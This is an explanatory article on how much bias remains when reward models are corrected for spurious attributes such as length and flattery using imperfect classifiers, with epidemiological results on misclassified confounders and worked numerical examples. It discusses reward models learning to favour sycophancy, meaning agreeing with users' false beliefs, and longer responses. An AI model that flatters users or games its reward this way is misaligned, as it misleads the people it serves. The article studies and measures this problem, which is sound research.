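# How much bias remains when reward models are corrected with estimated confounders

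## What a reward correction adjusts for, and where the classifier enters

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it to improve a language model's output, either by fine-tuning the language model towards high-scoring responses or by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The scores are useful only to the extent that they track quality. In practice, they also track features that please raters without making an answer better, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. These features are called spurious attributes.

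Developers try to subtract an attribute's influence from the reward, so they need to know which responses have that attribute. They can measure a response's length exactly, but they need a judge, usually a classifier, to detect flattery. Classifiers make mistakes, so some of the attribute's influence remains after the correction. Epidemiologists have studied how much remains since at least 1980, in studies where the outcome is disease and the imperfectly measured attribute is smoking.

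### How raters' tastes become reward

The training data for a reward model are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a note of which one a rater preferred. The usual link between those choices and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

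If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt matter, since adding ten points to all of them changes no probability.

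This procedure does not separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones. Suppose that raters, given two equally good responses, pick the more flattering one 73% of the time. The best-fitting model then scores the more flattering response one point higher. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the same process for length. If long responses are over-represented among the favoured ones, the reward model can learn to prefer length regardless of quality. They count this as irreducible error, because a larger set of judgements has the same bias.

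In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) identified which human judgements can lead a reward model to favour flattery. They took prompts in which the user holds a false belief and sorted the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the belief. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can raise one group's reward relative to the other's. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins determines which group gains. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction even though raters usually prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs. When Shapira and colleagues scored responses with public reward models, however, the average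 agreeing response scored higher than the average correcting one on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

### The reward equation and the basic correction

A simple equation captures the outcome of all this:

R = αQ + γS + noise.

Q is the quality of the response. S is 1 if the response has the spurious attribute and 0 if it does not. The weights α and γ measure how much Q and S each affect the reward model's score, and ideally γ would be zero. The noise term covers everything else that affects the score. For length, S can indicate whether the response is longer than the typical answer, or it can be the number of words, in which case γ is the reward per word.

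To correct the reward by subtraction, a developer labels each response for the attribute, estimates γ from the labelled responses, and subtracts the estimate from the reward of every response with the label. If Ŝ is the label and γ̂ is the estimate, the corrected reward is R − γ̂Ŝ. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form that covers several published methods. The developer regresses the reward on a list of measured features, then subtracts the targeted feature times its coefficient, leaving the other features' coefficients unchanged. A developer can also choose the coefficient by hand, as Lamparth and colleagues did in a demonstration with length, where they subtracted four or eight points of reward per hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

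Estimating γ is hard because nobody observes Q directly, which is why developers need a reward model. They can have experts grade a sample of responses, or use questions with checkable answers. Pairs of responses that differ only in the attribute would be better, but as Wang and colleagues point out, they are very hard to make. For example, there is no obvious way to cut a response from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else.

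### Three goals that are easy to confuse

"Removing length bias" can mean at least three things, and a subtraction that achieves one of them can fail to achieve the others. Suppose α and γ are both 1, quality has a variance of 1, and half of the responses are long and average 0.8 points higher in quality than the short ones. The average long response then gets a reward 1.8 points higher than the average short one, with 1 point due to length and 0.8 due to quality.

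A developer who wants zero correlation between the reward and length has to subtract the full 1.8 points from every long response, so that long and short responses have the same average reward. A long response then scores 0.8 points lower than a short one of the same quality.

Or the developer may want length to have no effect on the reward when quality is held fixed. The correction should then subtract 1, and long responses will still earn 0.8 points more on average because their quality is higher.

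Suppose an auditor grades a sample of responses for quality and regresses the reward on the grades to estimate how strongly the reward model responds to quality. If the regression omits length, the estimated weight on quality includes part of length's effect. The estimate is then α + γ·Cov(Q, S)/Var(Q), which is 1.2 here. Including length in the regression brings it back to 1.

Flattery can instead be negatively correlated with quality. If the reward model adds one point for flattery, but flattering responses lose one point on average for lower quality, the two effects cancel. Reward is then uncorrelated with flattery, even though a flattering response still scores one point higher than an equally good response without flattery.

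Published corrections have different targets. Shapira and colleagues subtract λA from the reward, where A marks agreement with a false belief and λ is the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than before. When training optimizes the reward only weakly, λ approaches the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses, so the target is zero correlation between corrected reward and agreement. If that difference is zero or favours correction on a prompt, the penalty under weak optimization is essentially zero, however much extra reward flattery earns at fixed quality.

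Wang and colleagues start from the fixed-quality idea, calling a reward model unbiased if its output would stay the same had the response been longer or shorter but otherwise unchanged. Without pairs of responses that differ only in length, they train for statistical independence between reward and length, which they describe as only a necessary condition. It is necessary only under their causal diagram, which assumes that the part of a response not influenced by length is independent of length. If hard questions get answers that are both longer and better, this assumption fails, and enforcing independence removes reward that was due to quality.

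The result of Lamparth and colleagues' regression depends on which features it includes. In the example, the coefficient on length is 1.8 when the regression contains only length and a constant, and 1 when a good measure of quality is added. They therefore describe their operation as removing an association rather than the feature's causal contribution.

### When the attribute is a confounder

A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause, which epidemiologists call the exposure, and an outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. *Confounding*, a chapter for people who review studies for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, defines a confounder slightly more loosely, as typically a cause of the outcome that is associated with the exposure but not affected by it.

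For the auditor above, quality is the exposure and the reward is the outcome. Length is a confounder if it raises the reward, is correlated with quality, and does not result from quality. It meets these conditions when the difficulty of the question affects both length and quality. A compliment that a language model adds to good and bad answers equally often is not a confounder. It is only a directly rewarded feature, which raises the reward when it should not, but the auditor can correctly estimate the weight on quality without adjusting for it.

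Length can also be a result of quality, since a thorough answer takes more words. Adjusting for length then removes part of the effect of quality, an error known as overadjustment. IARC gives the example of night work and breast cancer. If night work changes how people eat and exercise, and those changes raise the risk, a study that adjusts for diet and exercise removes part of the effect of night work.

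The exposure and the confounder also depend on the question. If the question is how flattery affects the reward, flattery is the exposure and quality is the confounder. The classifier's errors are then errors in measuring the exposure, and epidemiology has separate results for those.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the word "confounder" to traits of the raters. When users both write the prompts and judge the responses, medical experts tend to ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like those answers. Their expertise affects both the texts and the judgments, so it is a confounder in the strict sense. The paper treats features of the text that merely occur together, such as a formal tone and a professional topic, as a separate problem.

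Raters never saw the classifier's verdict Ŝ, so it cannot have influenced their choices; it only carries information about S. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) defines a confounder as a member of some minimal set of variables that together remove the bias. It calls a variable like Ŝ a surrogate confounder, because adjusting for it can reduce the bias but never help to eliminate it.

### The classifier's mistakes on 1,000 responses

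Shapira and colleagues list three ways to detect agreement: a language model acting as judge, a small model trained for the task, or a linear probe, which predicts agreement from a model's internal activations. They expect all three to be noisy, because users often imply their beliefs without stating them and a neutral answer can look like a mild endorsement.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses flatter the user, and the classifier judges 90% of the flattering responses and 90% of the others correctly.

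| | Flattering | Not flattering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The prevalence of flattery, the share of responses that truly have it, is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of flattering responses that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100. Specificity is the share of the other responses that it leaves unflagged, here 810 out of 900. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.8. It equals the flag rate among flattering responses (90%) minus the flag rate among the rest (10%), so J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags both groups at the same rate.

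Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for J. This classifier labels 900 of the 1,000 responses correctly, but a classifier that never flags anything would also get 900 right, and its J would be 0.

Half of the 180 flags are wrong, even though the classifier errs on only one in ten responses of either kind. This happens because prevalence is low. The classifier correctly flags 90 of the 100 positives, but it also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 negatives. IARC's *Information bias* describes the same problem in general-population studies of workplace hazards, where fewer than one person in ten may have been exposed and a test with low specificity produces many false positives.

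These mistakes affect both which responses are corrected and the estimate of γ. Suppose γ is 1 again and the developer has estimated it perfectly. Subtracting γ̂Ŝ takes the undeserved point away from 90 flattering responses, leaves it with the other 10, and takes a point from 90 responses that never had the bonus. But the developer's estimate of γ will probably be wrong too, because it comes from comparing flagged with unflagged responses, and half of the flagged ones are not flattering. Labelling more responses does not solve this. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods* that a larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the bias from measurement error remains at any sample size.

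It also matters which responses the classifier gets wrong. Error is nondifferential if the chance of a flag depends only on whether the response truly flatters. Sensitivity and specificity are then the same for good and bad responses and for high and low rewards. Error is differential if they vary with quality, with the reward, or with some other feature of the response. (The narrowest definition that van Smeden and colleagues give, for errors in an exposure, looks only at the outcome; a broader one includes other variables.)

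The table cannot show which type of error the classifier makes. Suppose half of the 900 responses without flattery are good and half are poor. If the error is nondifferential, each half contains 45 false flags. If the classifier instead tends to mistake warm, well-written answers for flattery, it might falsely flag 75 good responses and 15 poor ones. Specificity is then 83% for good responses and 97% for poor ones, but every number in the table stays the same.

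Hiding the reward from the classifier does not guarantee nondifferential error. Van Smeden and colleagues give the example of people who report their family history of a disease before anyone in the study has fallen ill. Those with a strong history may remember it more accurately, and they are also at higher risk, so the error is related to the outcome. Turning a continuous score into a yes or no can also make the error differential. Mildly flattering responses score near the cut-off, where the classifier errs most, and raters probably give them a smaller bonus than grossly flattering ones.

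### Why epidemiologists met the problem first

Epidemiologists can rarely assign exposures at random. To find out whether coffee causes cancer, they compare people who drink it with people who do not, and adjust for other known differences, often using questionnaires. Smoking is an obvious one, because it causes several cancers and heavy coffee drinkers smoke more. If the questionnaire records only whether a person has ever smoked, someone who gave up at twenty counts the same as someone who has smoked a packet a day for forty years. Among people who have ever smoked, the heavier smokers still tend to drink more coffee, so some cancers caused by smoking are wrongly attributed to coffee. The error that remains after such an adjustment is called residual confounding. According to IARC's *Drinking Coffee, Mate, and Very Hot Beverages* (2018), most of the studies that linked coffee to bladder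 cancer had not adjusted adequately for smoking. The general problem was familiar long before that, and *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) treats a misclassified confounder as a separate case.

The auditor's problem of finding the right weight on quality matches the coffee example, with quality in place of coffee, the reward in place of cancer, flattery in place of smoking and the classifier in place of the questionnaire. The analogy fits less closely for a developer who subtracts γ̂Ŝ. An epidemiologist wants one number for a whole population and has no reason to alter anyone's record. The developer changes the score of each response and then trains or selects on the new scores, so each wrong flag also changes how the misclassified response ranks against competing responses.

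## Theory: does adjusting for a misclassified confounder bring the estimate closer to the truth?

An auditor measuring how strongly a reward model responds to quality can simplify the grades to good and poor. If flattery is a confounder and the auditor has only a classifier's flags for it, the auditor needs to distinguish three quantities. The crude estimate is the difference in average reward between good and poor answers. The true effect is this difference when good and poor answers have the same mix of flattery. For the adjusted estimate, the auditor computes the difference separately for flagged and unflagged answers, then averages the two results, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

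Suppose that good and poor answers are equally common, that 60% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones flatter the user, and that quality and flattery each add one point of reward. The true effect of quality is 1, but the crude estimate is 1.4. If a classifier labels flattery with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, adjusting for its labels gives an estimate of 1.17, which is closer but still too high.

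Sander Greenland argued in *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) that misclassifying a confounder causes a partial loss of the ability to control confounding, so the adjusted estimate generally falls between the crude estimate and the truth. Epidemiologists cited this claim for three decades without a proof. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011) then proved it under an extra condition in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, and gave a counterexample in which the condition fails.

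### Why the adjusted estimate usually lands in between

The proof assumes that there is only one confounder and that the classifier's error is nondifferential with respect to both exposure (quality) and outcome (reward). It also requires the confounder to move the outcome in the same direction in both exposure groups. Flattery must either raise the reward of both good and poor answers or lower both, though the size of the effect can differ.

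If flattery raises the reward and is more common in good answers, the crude estimate is too high. Because the classifier errs equally often on good and poor answers, its flags are also more common in good answers. Flagged answers receive higher rewards in both quality groups, so adjusting for the flag lowers the estimate, as adjusting for flattery itself would.

It remains to show that the adjusted estimate does not fall below the truth. In the example, 93% of the flagged good answers really flatter the user, but only 69% of the flagged poor ones do. Among unflagged answers, the shares are 14% and 3%. Good answers therefore keep some of their undeserved advantage among both flagged and unflagged answers. To prove this in general, Ogburn and VanderWeele hold the true average outcome fixed and vary the link between confounder and exposure. The adjusted average for the exposed group is lowest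 when there is no link, where it equals the true average. If flattery is more common in poor answers, all the inequalities reverse, and the adjusted estimate still lies between the unadjusted estimate and the truth.

The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of the outcome, so it covers a continuous reward. Under the same conditions, increasing the classifier's sensitivity or specificity always reduces the remaining bias, as long as both are at least 50%. If flattery is more common in good answers to requests for encouragement but more common in poor answers to maths questions, the result holds for each kind of prompt separately but may not hold for the pooled estimate.

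A similar result holds for a developer who subtracts γ̂ from every flagged response. Let Δ be the share of good answers that flatter minus the share of poor answers that do. With nondifferential error, the flag rates of the two groups differ by JΔ, so the corrected reward gap between good and poor answers is

α + Δ(γ − Jγ̂).

Without a correction the gap is α + γΔ, and ideally it would be α. The corrected gap lies between these two values whenever Jγ̂ is between 0 and γ. In the example, subtracting one point per flag reduces the gap from 1.4 to 1.08. If a developer subtracts more than γ/J per flag, the correction overshoots α.

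### When the confounder helps one group and hurts the other

The extra condition fails if flattery pleases raters in a good answer but irritates them in a poor one. Epidemiologists call this a qualitative interaction. Ogburn and VanderWeele suggest thiazide as a possible medical example. The drug lowers blood pressure in most people but raises blood sugar in diabetics. In a study of whether diabetes causes hypertension, it could protect people without diabetes and harm people with it.

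Their counterexample has 1,194 people, and the outcome is a disease:

| | Confounder present | Confounder absent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 39 of 339 ill (11.5%) | 5 of 214 ill (2.3%) |
| Unexposed | 1 of 201 ill (0.5%) | 40 of 440 ill (9.1%) |

The confounder raises the risk among the exposed and lowers it among the unexposed. If both groups had the same mix of the confounder as the whole population, the exposed would have 1.246 times the risk of the unexposed. The crude risk ratio, which ignores the confounder, is almost the same, at 1.244, because the two opposite distortions nearly cancel.

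Now suppose that a test detects everyone who has the confounder but also flags a quarter of those without it. Adjusting for this test gives a risk ratio of 1.203, which is further from the truth than the unadjusted ratio. The adjusted risk difference, however, is closer to the truth than the crude one. The true difference is 0.013, the crude one is 0.016 and the adjusted one is 0.012, so the adjusted figure again falls outside the range between the other two. An auditor of rewards works with differences, so adjusting would still reduce the error in this example.

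A more accurate classifier can also leave more bias in this setting. With specificity fixed at 75%, the bias in the adjusted odds ratio shrinks as sensitivity falls from 100%, reaches zero at 68%, and grows again below that.

Ogburn and VanderWeele found that one estimate, the effect among the exposed, does not need the extra condition. Here, that effect is how much less reward the good answers would have earned had they been poor. The auditor would estimate it by comparing good and poor answers at each flag value, then weighting each comparison by how common that value is among the good answers. If the error is nondifferential, this estimate always lies between the crude estimate and the true one.

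### Checking the condition from the flags

Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proved that data can confirm the condition as well as refute it. Because nobody observes the true confounder, Ogburn and VanderWeele had thought that data could only refute it. Within each quality group, the reward gap between flagged and unflagged answers is smaller than the gap between flattering and other answers, but it has the same sign if the classifier does better than chance. The auditor can therefore confirm the condition by checking that flagged answers score higher than unflagged ones in both groups, or lower in both.

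In the counterexample, this check would have given a warning. Among the exposed, flagged people are ill more often than unflagged people (10.3% against 2.3%), but among the unexposed they are ill less often (3.5% against 9.1%).

Peña also drew 10,000 sets of probabilities at random to see how often adjustment goes wrong. The theorem's condition held in 4,891 of them, and in all of these the adjusted estimate was between the crude estimate and the truth, as it must be. It was also in between in 4,460 of the other 5,109, or 94% of the time overall. But it was typically closer to the crude estimate than to the truth, partly because most of the random classifiers were bad. When both error rates can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the average absolute value of J is one third. As Peña notes, real populations are not random draws, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often adjustment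 helps in practice.

In some cases, the adjusted estimate is sure to lie between the unadjusted estimate and the truth even without the condition. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2021) identifies a set of balanced cases. In the auditor's terms, half of the answers flatter, the classifier is equally accurate on flattering and non-flattering answers, and the share of good answers among the flattering ones equals the share of poor answers among the rest. The result holds if that share and the classifier's accuracy are both at least 50%, however flattery affects the reward among good and poor answers. This balance isn't necessary if every variable is continuous and every relationship is linear, because a linear model gives the confounder the same effect at every level of the exposure, which rules out the troublesome interaction.

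### Attributes that come in degrees

Greenland's claim holds less reliably for a confounder with more than two levels, such as flattery that can be absent, mild or gross. Hermann Brenner showed in 1993 that adjusting for this kind of confounder when it is misclassified can leave more bias than no adjustment, or reverse the direction of the bias.

Ogburn and VanderWeele (2013) found sufficient conditions for adjustment to bring the estimate closer to the truth when the confounder has ordered levels. The outcome must consistently rise with the confounder in both exposure groups or consistently fall in both, and the chance of exposure must also consistently rise or fall with the confounder. Larger errors must be no more likely than smaller ones, so a classifier must mistake gross flattery for mild flattery at least as often as for none. *On the bias of adjusting for a non-differentially mismeasured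 discrete confounder* (Peña, Balgi and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to exposures with more than two levels, such as grades from one to five. It also gives a version for unordered categories, but this requires all the categories to be equally common and the errors to be spread evenly over the wrong ones.

*A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) allows the confounder to have any number of levels or be continuous. The outcome and exposure must still rise or fall steadily with it. The measurement must also meet a condition that holds in several common cases, such as a true value plus normally distributed noise, a continuous value sorted into bins, or a yes-or-no flag whose probability of being "yes" rises with the true value along a logistic curve.

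A yes-or-no flag for flattery made with a cut-off can have differential error if the true confounder is only "flattering" or "not flattering". If the true confounder is the degree of flattery, the same flag can be nondifferential, and the cut-off alone does not make the adjustment fail. Zhang and Lee reviewed earlier counterexamples in which adjusting for a yes-or-no version of a continuous confounder increased bias. In each one, the outcome or the exposure did not consistently rise or consistently fall as the confounder increased. This could happen with rewards if raters enjoy a little flattery but dislike a lot of it.

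### Errors in the quality grades

All of these results assume that only the confounder is measured with error, but an auditor's quality grades contain mistakes too. Suppose noise in the grades shrinks the estimated weight on quality from 1 to 0.8, and confounding by flattery raises it by 0.2. The crude estimate is then right by accident, and even a perfect adjustment for flattery would bring it down to about 0.8.

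Greenland and Robins showed in 1985 that when misclassification is present, controlling for a covariate can increase the net bias, even if the covariate would be a confounder under perfect classification. They also criticized the common rule of keeping a covariate if adjusting for it noticeably changes the estimate. Following this rule in the example, the auditor would see the estimate move by 0.2, conclude that flattery had been distorting it, and keep the worse estimate.

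The rule can also mislead in the other direction. Adjusting with a poor classifier barely changes the estimate, which looks like evidence that there was little confounding. *Mismeasurement and the resonance of strong confounders* (1996), by Marshall and Hastrup, makes this point about strong risk factors and shows that, with yes-or-no variables and 15% misclassification, a factor with no effect could appear to change the risk of disease by as much as 50%. Only strong confounding produces errors that large, but measurement error also makes strong confounding harder to detect.

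Those calculations assume that the errors in the two variables are independent. Marshall and co-authors dropped this assumption in a sequel, *Mismeasurement and the resonance of strong confounders* (1999). Correlated errors can increase, reduce or reverse the bias in the harmless factor's estimated effect. They can also make two risk factors look positively correlated when the true correlation is negative. Errors are likely to be correlated when an auditor uses the same language model to grade quality and detect flattery, because an answer the model misunderstands can get both a wrong grade and a wrong flag.

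### Real flattery or what the classifier calls flattery

Sometimes the imperfect record of a confounder is the right thing to adjust for. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2020) discuss this setting in *Quantitative bias analysis for a misclassified confounder*. In a study of whether antidepressants lead to hip fractures, for example, the confounder may be use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. A doctor may know about the sedatives a patient has on prescription but not those bought over the counter. If the doctor decides on antidepressants from this incomplete record, adjusting for the record removes the confounding, because actual use influenced the decision only through what the record contained.

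The other setting is a study of flu vaccination and death among old people. The doctor sees how frail a patient is and considers it when deciding whether to vaccinate, but the researcher has only a rough indicator of frailty from the health records, so adjusting for the indicator leaves some confounding.

In the antidepressant example the recorded value influences the exposure, but the same reasoning applies if a recorded value influences the outcome. For rewards, the remaining bias depends on whether raters reacted to real flattery or to what the classifier calls flattery. Suppose the classifier flags phrases such as "great question", and raters give higher scores for exactly those phrases, sincere or not. The classifier then makes many mistakes by the developer's definition of flattery, but adjusting for its flags is enough to remove the bias because they record exactly what raised the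 scores. If raters instead responded to an answer taking the user's side on a disputed point, and the classifier often misses this, some of the bias will remain. The second case is probably more common, because raters judge the text and never see the flags. A classifier's accuracy by the developer's definition doesn't show how much bias will remain, since raters may have responded to something else.

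For the second setting, Nab and colleagues derived the bias that remains under two methods of adjustment. Inverse probability weighting gives each answer a weight of one divided by the probability of its quality grade given its flag. After weighting, good and poor answers have the same mix of flags. The remaining bias in the weight on quality is

γ × [(1 − ℓ)(φ₁₀ − φ₀₀) + ℓ(φ₁₁ − φ₀₁)].

Here ℓ is the share of answers that are flagged. Each φ is the share of truly flattering answers in one group, where the first subscript is 1 for good answers and 0 for poor ones, and the second is 1 for flagged answers and 0 for unflagged ones. The expression is the flattery bonus times the difference in the share of truly flattering answers between good and poor answers with the same flag status, averaged over flagged and unflagged answers.

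One of the settings that Nab and colleagues simulated translates easily. Half of the answers flatter, and 45% of those are good, compared with 90% of the others. Quality adds one point and flattery adds two. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 47.5% of the answers. Among the flagged ones, 90% of the good answers and 99% of the poor ones really flatter. Among the unflagged ones, the shares are 5% and 37%. The bias is therefore

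2 × [0.525 × (0.05 − 0.367) + 0.475 × (0.90 − 0.99)] = −0.42,

and the estimated weight on quality is 0.58 when it should be 1. Without any adjustment, the estimate would be −0.03, and the reward model would seem to ignore quality altogether.

Ordinary regression on quality and the flag gives a bias of −0.34 in this case. Regression gives more influence to the flag group with the more even mix of good and poor answers, while weighting counts each group by its size. The biases from the two methods can differ in size but always have the same sign.

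The confidence intervals do not account for this bias. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassified confounding variable* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of the same work, reports how often the intervals did so in 5,000 simulated data sets per setting. With 1,000 observations and no misclassification, the rate was 95% for regression and 99% for weighting, whose standard errors were somewhat too large. In the setting above, it was 2% for regression and 3% for weighting. Across all four settings with misclassification, it ranged from 2 to 49% for regression and from 3 to 68% for weighting. With only 100 observations, the rates were much higher (78% for weighting in the setting above, for example). The estimates were just as biased, but the intervals were wide enough to include the true value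 more often.

Nab and colleagues also applied their expressions to 1,409 Americans who took either diuretics or beta blockers, with overweight as the confounder. Participants reported their height and weight, and technicians also measured both. Before adjustment, systolic blood pressure was 4.03 points lower with diuretics. Weighting by self-reported overweight reduced the difference to 3.52 points, and weighting by measured overweight reduced it to 3.59. If Greenland's claim held here, the self-report figure would be between 3.59 and 4.03, but it was 0.07 points below that range. This may be chance, since the confidence intervals are more than four points wide, or reporting errors may have depended on treatment or blood pressure.

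### When good answers attract the false flags

Nondifferential error is a strong assumption for a classifier that reads the same text as the reward model. A warm tone may raise the reward and also cause the classifier to flag flattery where there is none. A good answer often tells the user what they got right before correcting the rest, and a classifier can mistake that for flattery. If both models are trained from the same base model, they may also share its errors.

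Nutrition researchers face a similar problem. Day, Wong and colleagues (2004), in *Correlated measurement error*, point out that the standard tools for assessing diet measure many nutrients at once, so the errors for different nutrients are correlated. For example, a person who underreports how much they eat will underreport both fat and fibre.

A small example shows what differential error can do. Quality and flattery are independent, half of the answers are good, half flatter, and each adds one point of reward. There is no confounding, so the crude reward gap between good and poor answers is 1, which is correct. The classifier catches 90% of the flattering answers in both groups. It falsely flags 5% of the poor answers without flattery, but 35% of the good ones. The developer knows the exact bonus and subtracts one point per flag. For 2,000 answers, the result is:

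| | Answers | Flagged | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, flattering | 500 | 450 | 2 | 1.10 |
| Good, not flattering | 500 | 175 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Poor, flattering | 500 | 450 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Poor, not flattering | 500 | 25 | 0 | −0.05 |

The average good answer now scores 0.875 and the average poor one 0.025, so the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.85. This reduction of 0.15 equals the difference between the share of good answers the classifier flags (62.5%) and the share of poor ones (47.5%). The entire reduction comes from answers without flattery, where the gap is down to 0.70. A classifier that falsely flagged 20% of both good and poor answers without flattery would have the same overall sensitivity and specificity but would leave the gap at 1.

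The correction still helps in some ways. Before it, a poor answer with flattery scored the same as a good answer without flattery. Now the poor answer scores, on average, 0.55 below the good one. The advantage of flattery falls from 1 to 0.45 among good answers and to 0.15 among poor ones. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the language model's possible answers differ in flattery, compared with how often they differ in quality.

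Adjusting for the flag makes the auditor's estimate worse. Regressing the reward on quality alone gives the correct weight on quality, 1, but adding the flag to the regression lowers it to 0.89. The flag depends on both flattery and quality, so comparing answers with the same flag creates a correlation between the two, which are otherwise uncorrelated. Among flagged answers, 72% of the good ones actually flatter, compared with 95% of the poor ones. The good answers therefore get less of the flattery bonus on average, which lowers the estimated weight on quality.

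Peña's check would not catch this. The condition appears to hold, since flagged answers score higher than unflagged ones by 0.59 points among good answers and 0.85 among poor ones. But the check is valid only if the error is nondifferential. Peña and colleagues warn that differential error can have unpredictable results, particularly when its pattern is unknown, and Zhang and Lee leave a general theorem for it to future work. To find the pattern, the auditor would need true flattery labels as well as quality grades, and would have to compare the false-flag rates of good and poor answers. If the poor answers had the 35% rate and the good ones the 5% rate, the same subtraction would widen the gap to 1.15.

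## Theory: how much of the correlation survives

Adjusting for a classifier's imperfect flag usually moves an estimate towards the truth, but may not move it far. If the classifier's error is nondifferential and the relationships are linear, how far the estimate moves depends mainly on φ², the squared correlation between the true attribute S and the flag Ŝ. The squared correlation is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one.

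The formulas below come from applying standard measurement-error algebra to a yes-or-no flag. They are not a published theorem about reward models. Carroll and Ruppert (2002) give the version for continuous variables in a course based on their textbook with L. A. Stefanski.

### From error rates to the residual fraction

Let p be the prevalence of the attribute and q the share of responses that the classifier flags. The flag rate among responses with the attribute exceeds the rate among the others by Youden's J, so q = (1 − specificity) + Jp. The covariance between attribute and flag is this difference in rates times p(1 − p), or Jp(1 − p). The attribute has variance p(1 − p) and the flag has variance q(1 − q). Dividing the squared covariance by both variances gives

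φ² = J²p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 10% flattered the user, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. It flagged 18% of the responses, so φ² = 0.64 × 0.09 / (0.18 × 0.82) = 0.39.

Suppose a developer regresses the reward on the flag and subtracts the fitted slope from every flagged response. With nondifferential error, the reward's covariance with the flag is J times its covariance with the attribute. The slope b is therefore J·Cov(R, S) / [q(1 − q)]. Subtracting bŜ lowers the covariance between reward and attribute by b·Jp(1 − p), which leaves

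Cov(R − bŜ, S) = (1 − φ²)·Cov(R, S).

In the example, 61% of the covariance survives.

The loss is this large, even with a 90% accurate classifier, because the classifier's errors reduce the correction twice. The first reduction is in the estimated slope. In *Mind the Gap*, a commentary on studies that use a classifier's output as data, Yang, Adomavicius and colleagues (2021) show that the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the sum of the two precisions minus 1. The precisions are the share of flagged responses that have the attribute (here 50%) and the share of unflagged ones that lack it (99%), so the developer estimates only 49% of the true difference in reward. The second reduction comes when the developer subtracts this estimate from the flagged responses, which include 90% of the flattering responses but also 10% of the others. The subtraction therefore narrows the gap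 between the two groups by only 80% of the estimate, which is 39% of the true difference.

Misclassifying a binary attribute can shrink a slope much more than a similar error in a continuous variable. *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (Skarstein, Bastos and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison from a 2003 textbook by Paul Gustafson, in which a 10% error in a continuous variable shrinks the slope by only 1%, while a sensitivity and specificity of 90% shrink it by 20%. The 20% applies when half of the cases have the attribute. When only 10% do, the slope shrinks by 51%.

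A developer who checks the correction with the same classifier will not notice the surviving covariance, because the regression makes the average corrected reward of flagged and unflagged responses exactly equal, however accurate the classifier is. A check before the correction also underestimates the bias. As Landeiro and Culotta (2017) point out in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, the reward's correlation with a predicted attribute understates its correlation with the true one.

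The residual fraction 1 − φ² applies to the whole covariance between reward and attribute, including the part that comes from quality. Suppose half of all responses have a confident tone, which adds one point of reward, and that these responses are also 0.8 points better on average. The reward gap is then 1.8 points. With a 90% accurate classifier, the regression subtracts 1.44 points from each flagged response and leaves a gap of 0.65, or 36% of the original. But a confident response now scores, on average, 0.15 points less than an equally good response without the confident tone, so the correction has gone too far for a developer who wants tone to have no effect at fixed quality.

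### How accurate the classifier has to be

The table shows how much of the covariance between reward and attribute is left when sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Left at 50% prevalence | Left at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 83% |
| 90% | 36% | 61% |
| 95% | 19% | 39% |
| 99% | 4% | 10% |

To halve the covariance, a developer needs sensitivity and specificity of about 85% each if half of the responses have the attribute, and about 93% if a tenth do. To cut it to a tenth, the developer needs about 97.4% and 99%, respectively.

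Many classifiers in published research fall short of this. Yang and colleagues found 13 recent papers, mostly in information systems journals, that fed a classifier's output into a regression. Six of them reported how well the classifier worked, and overall accuracy ranged from 60% to 87%. If prevalence were 50% and each classifier produced as many false positives as false negatives, the least accurate would leave 96% of the covariance and the most accurate would leave 45%.

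When the attribute is rare, false flags do more harm than misses. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90% and a prevalence of 10%, 61% of the covariance is left. Raising sensitivity to 99% reduces this only to 53%, but raising specificity to 99% instead reduces it to 20%. Both changes give the same Youden's J, 0.89, so a developer cannot predict from J alone how well a regression-based correction will work.

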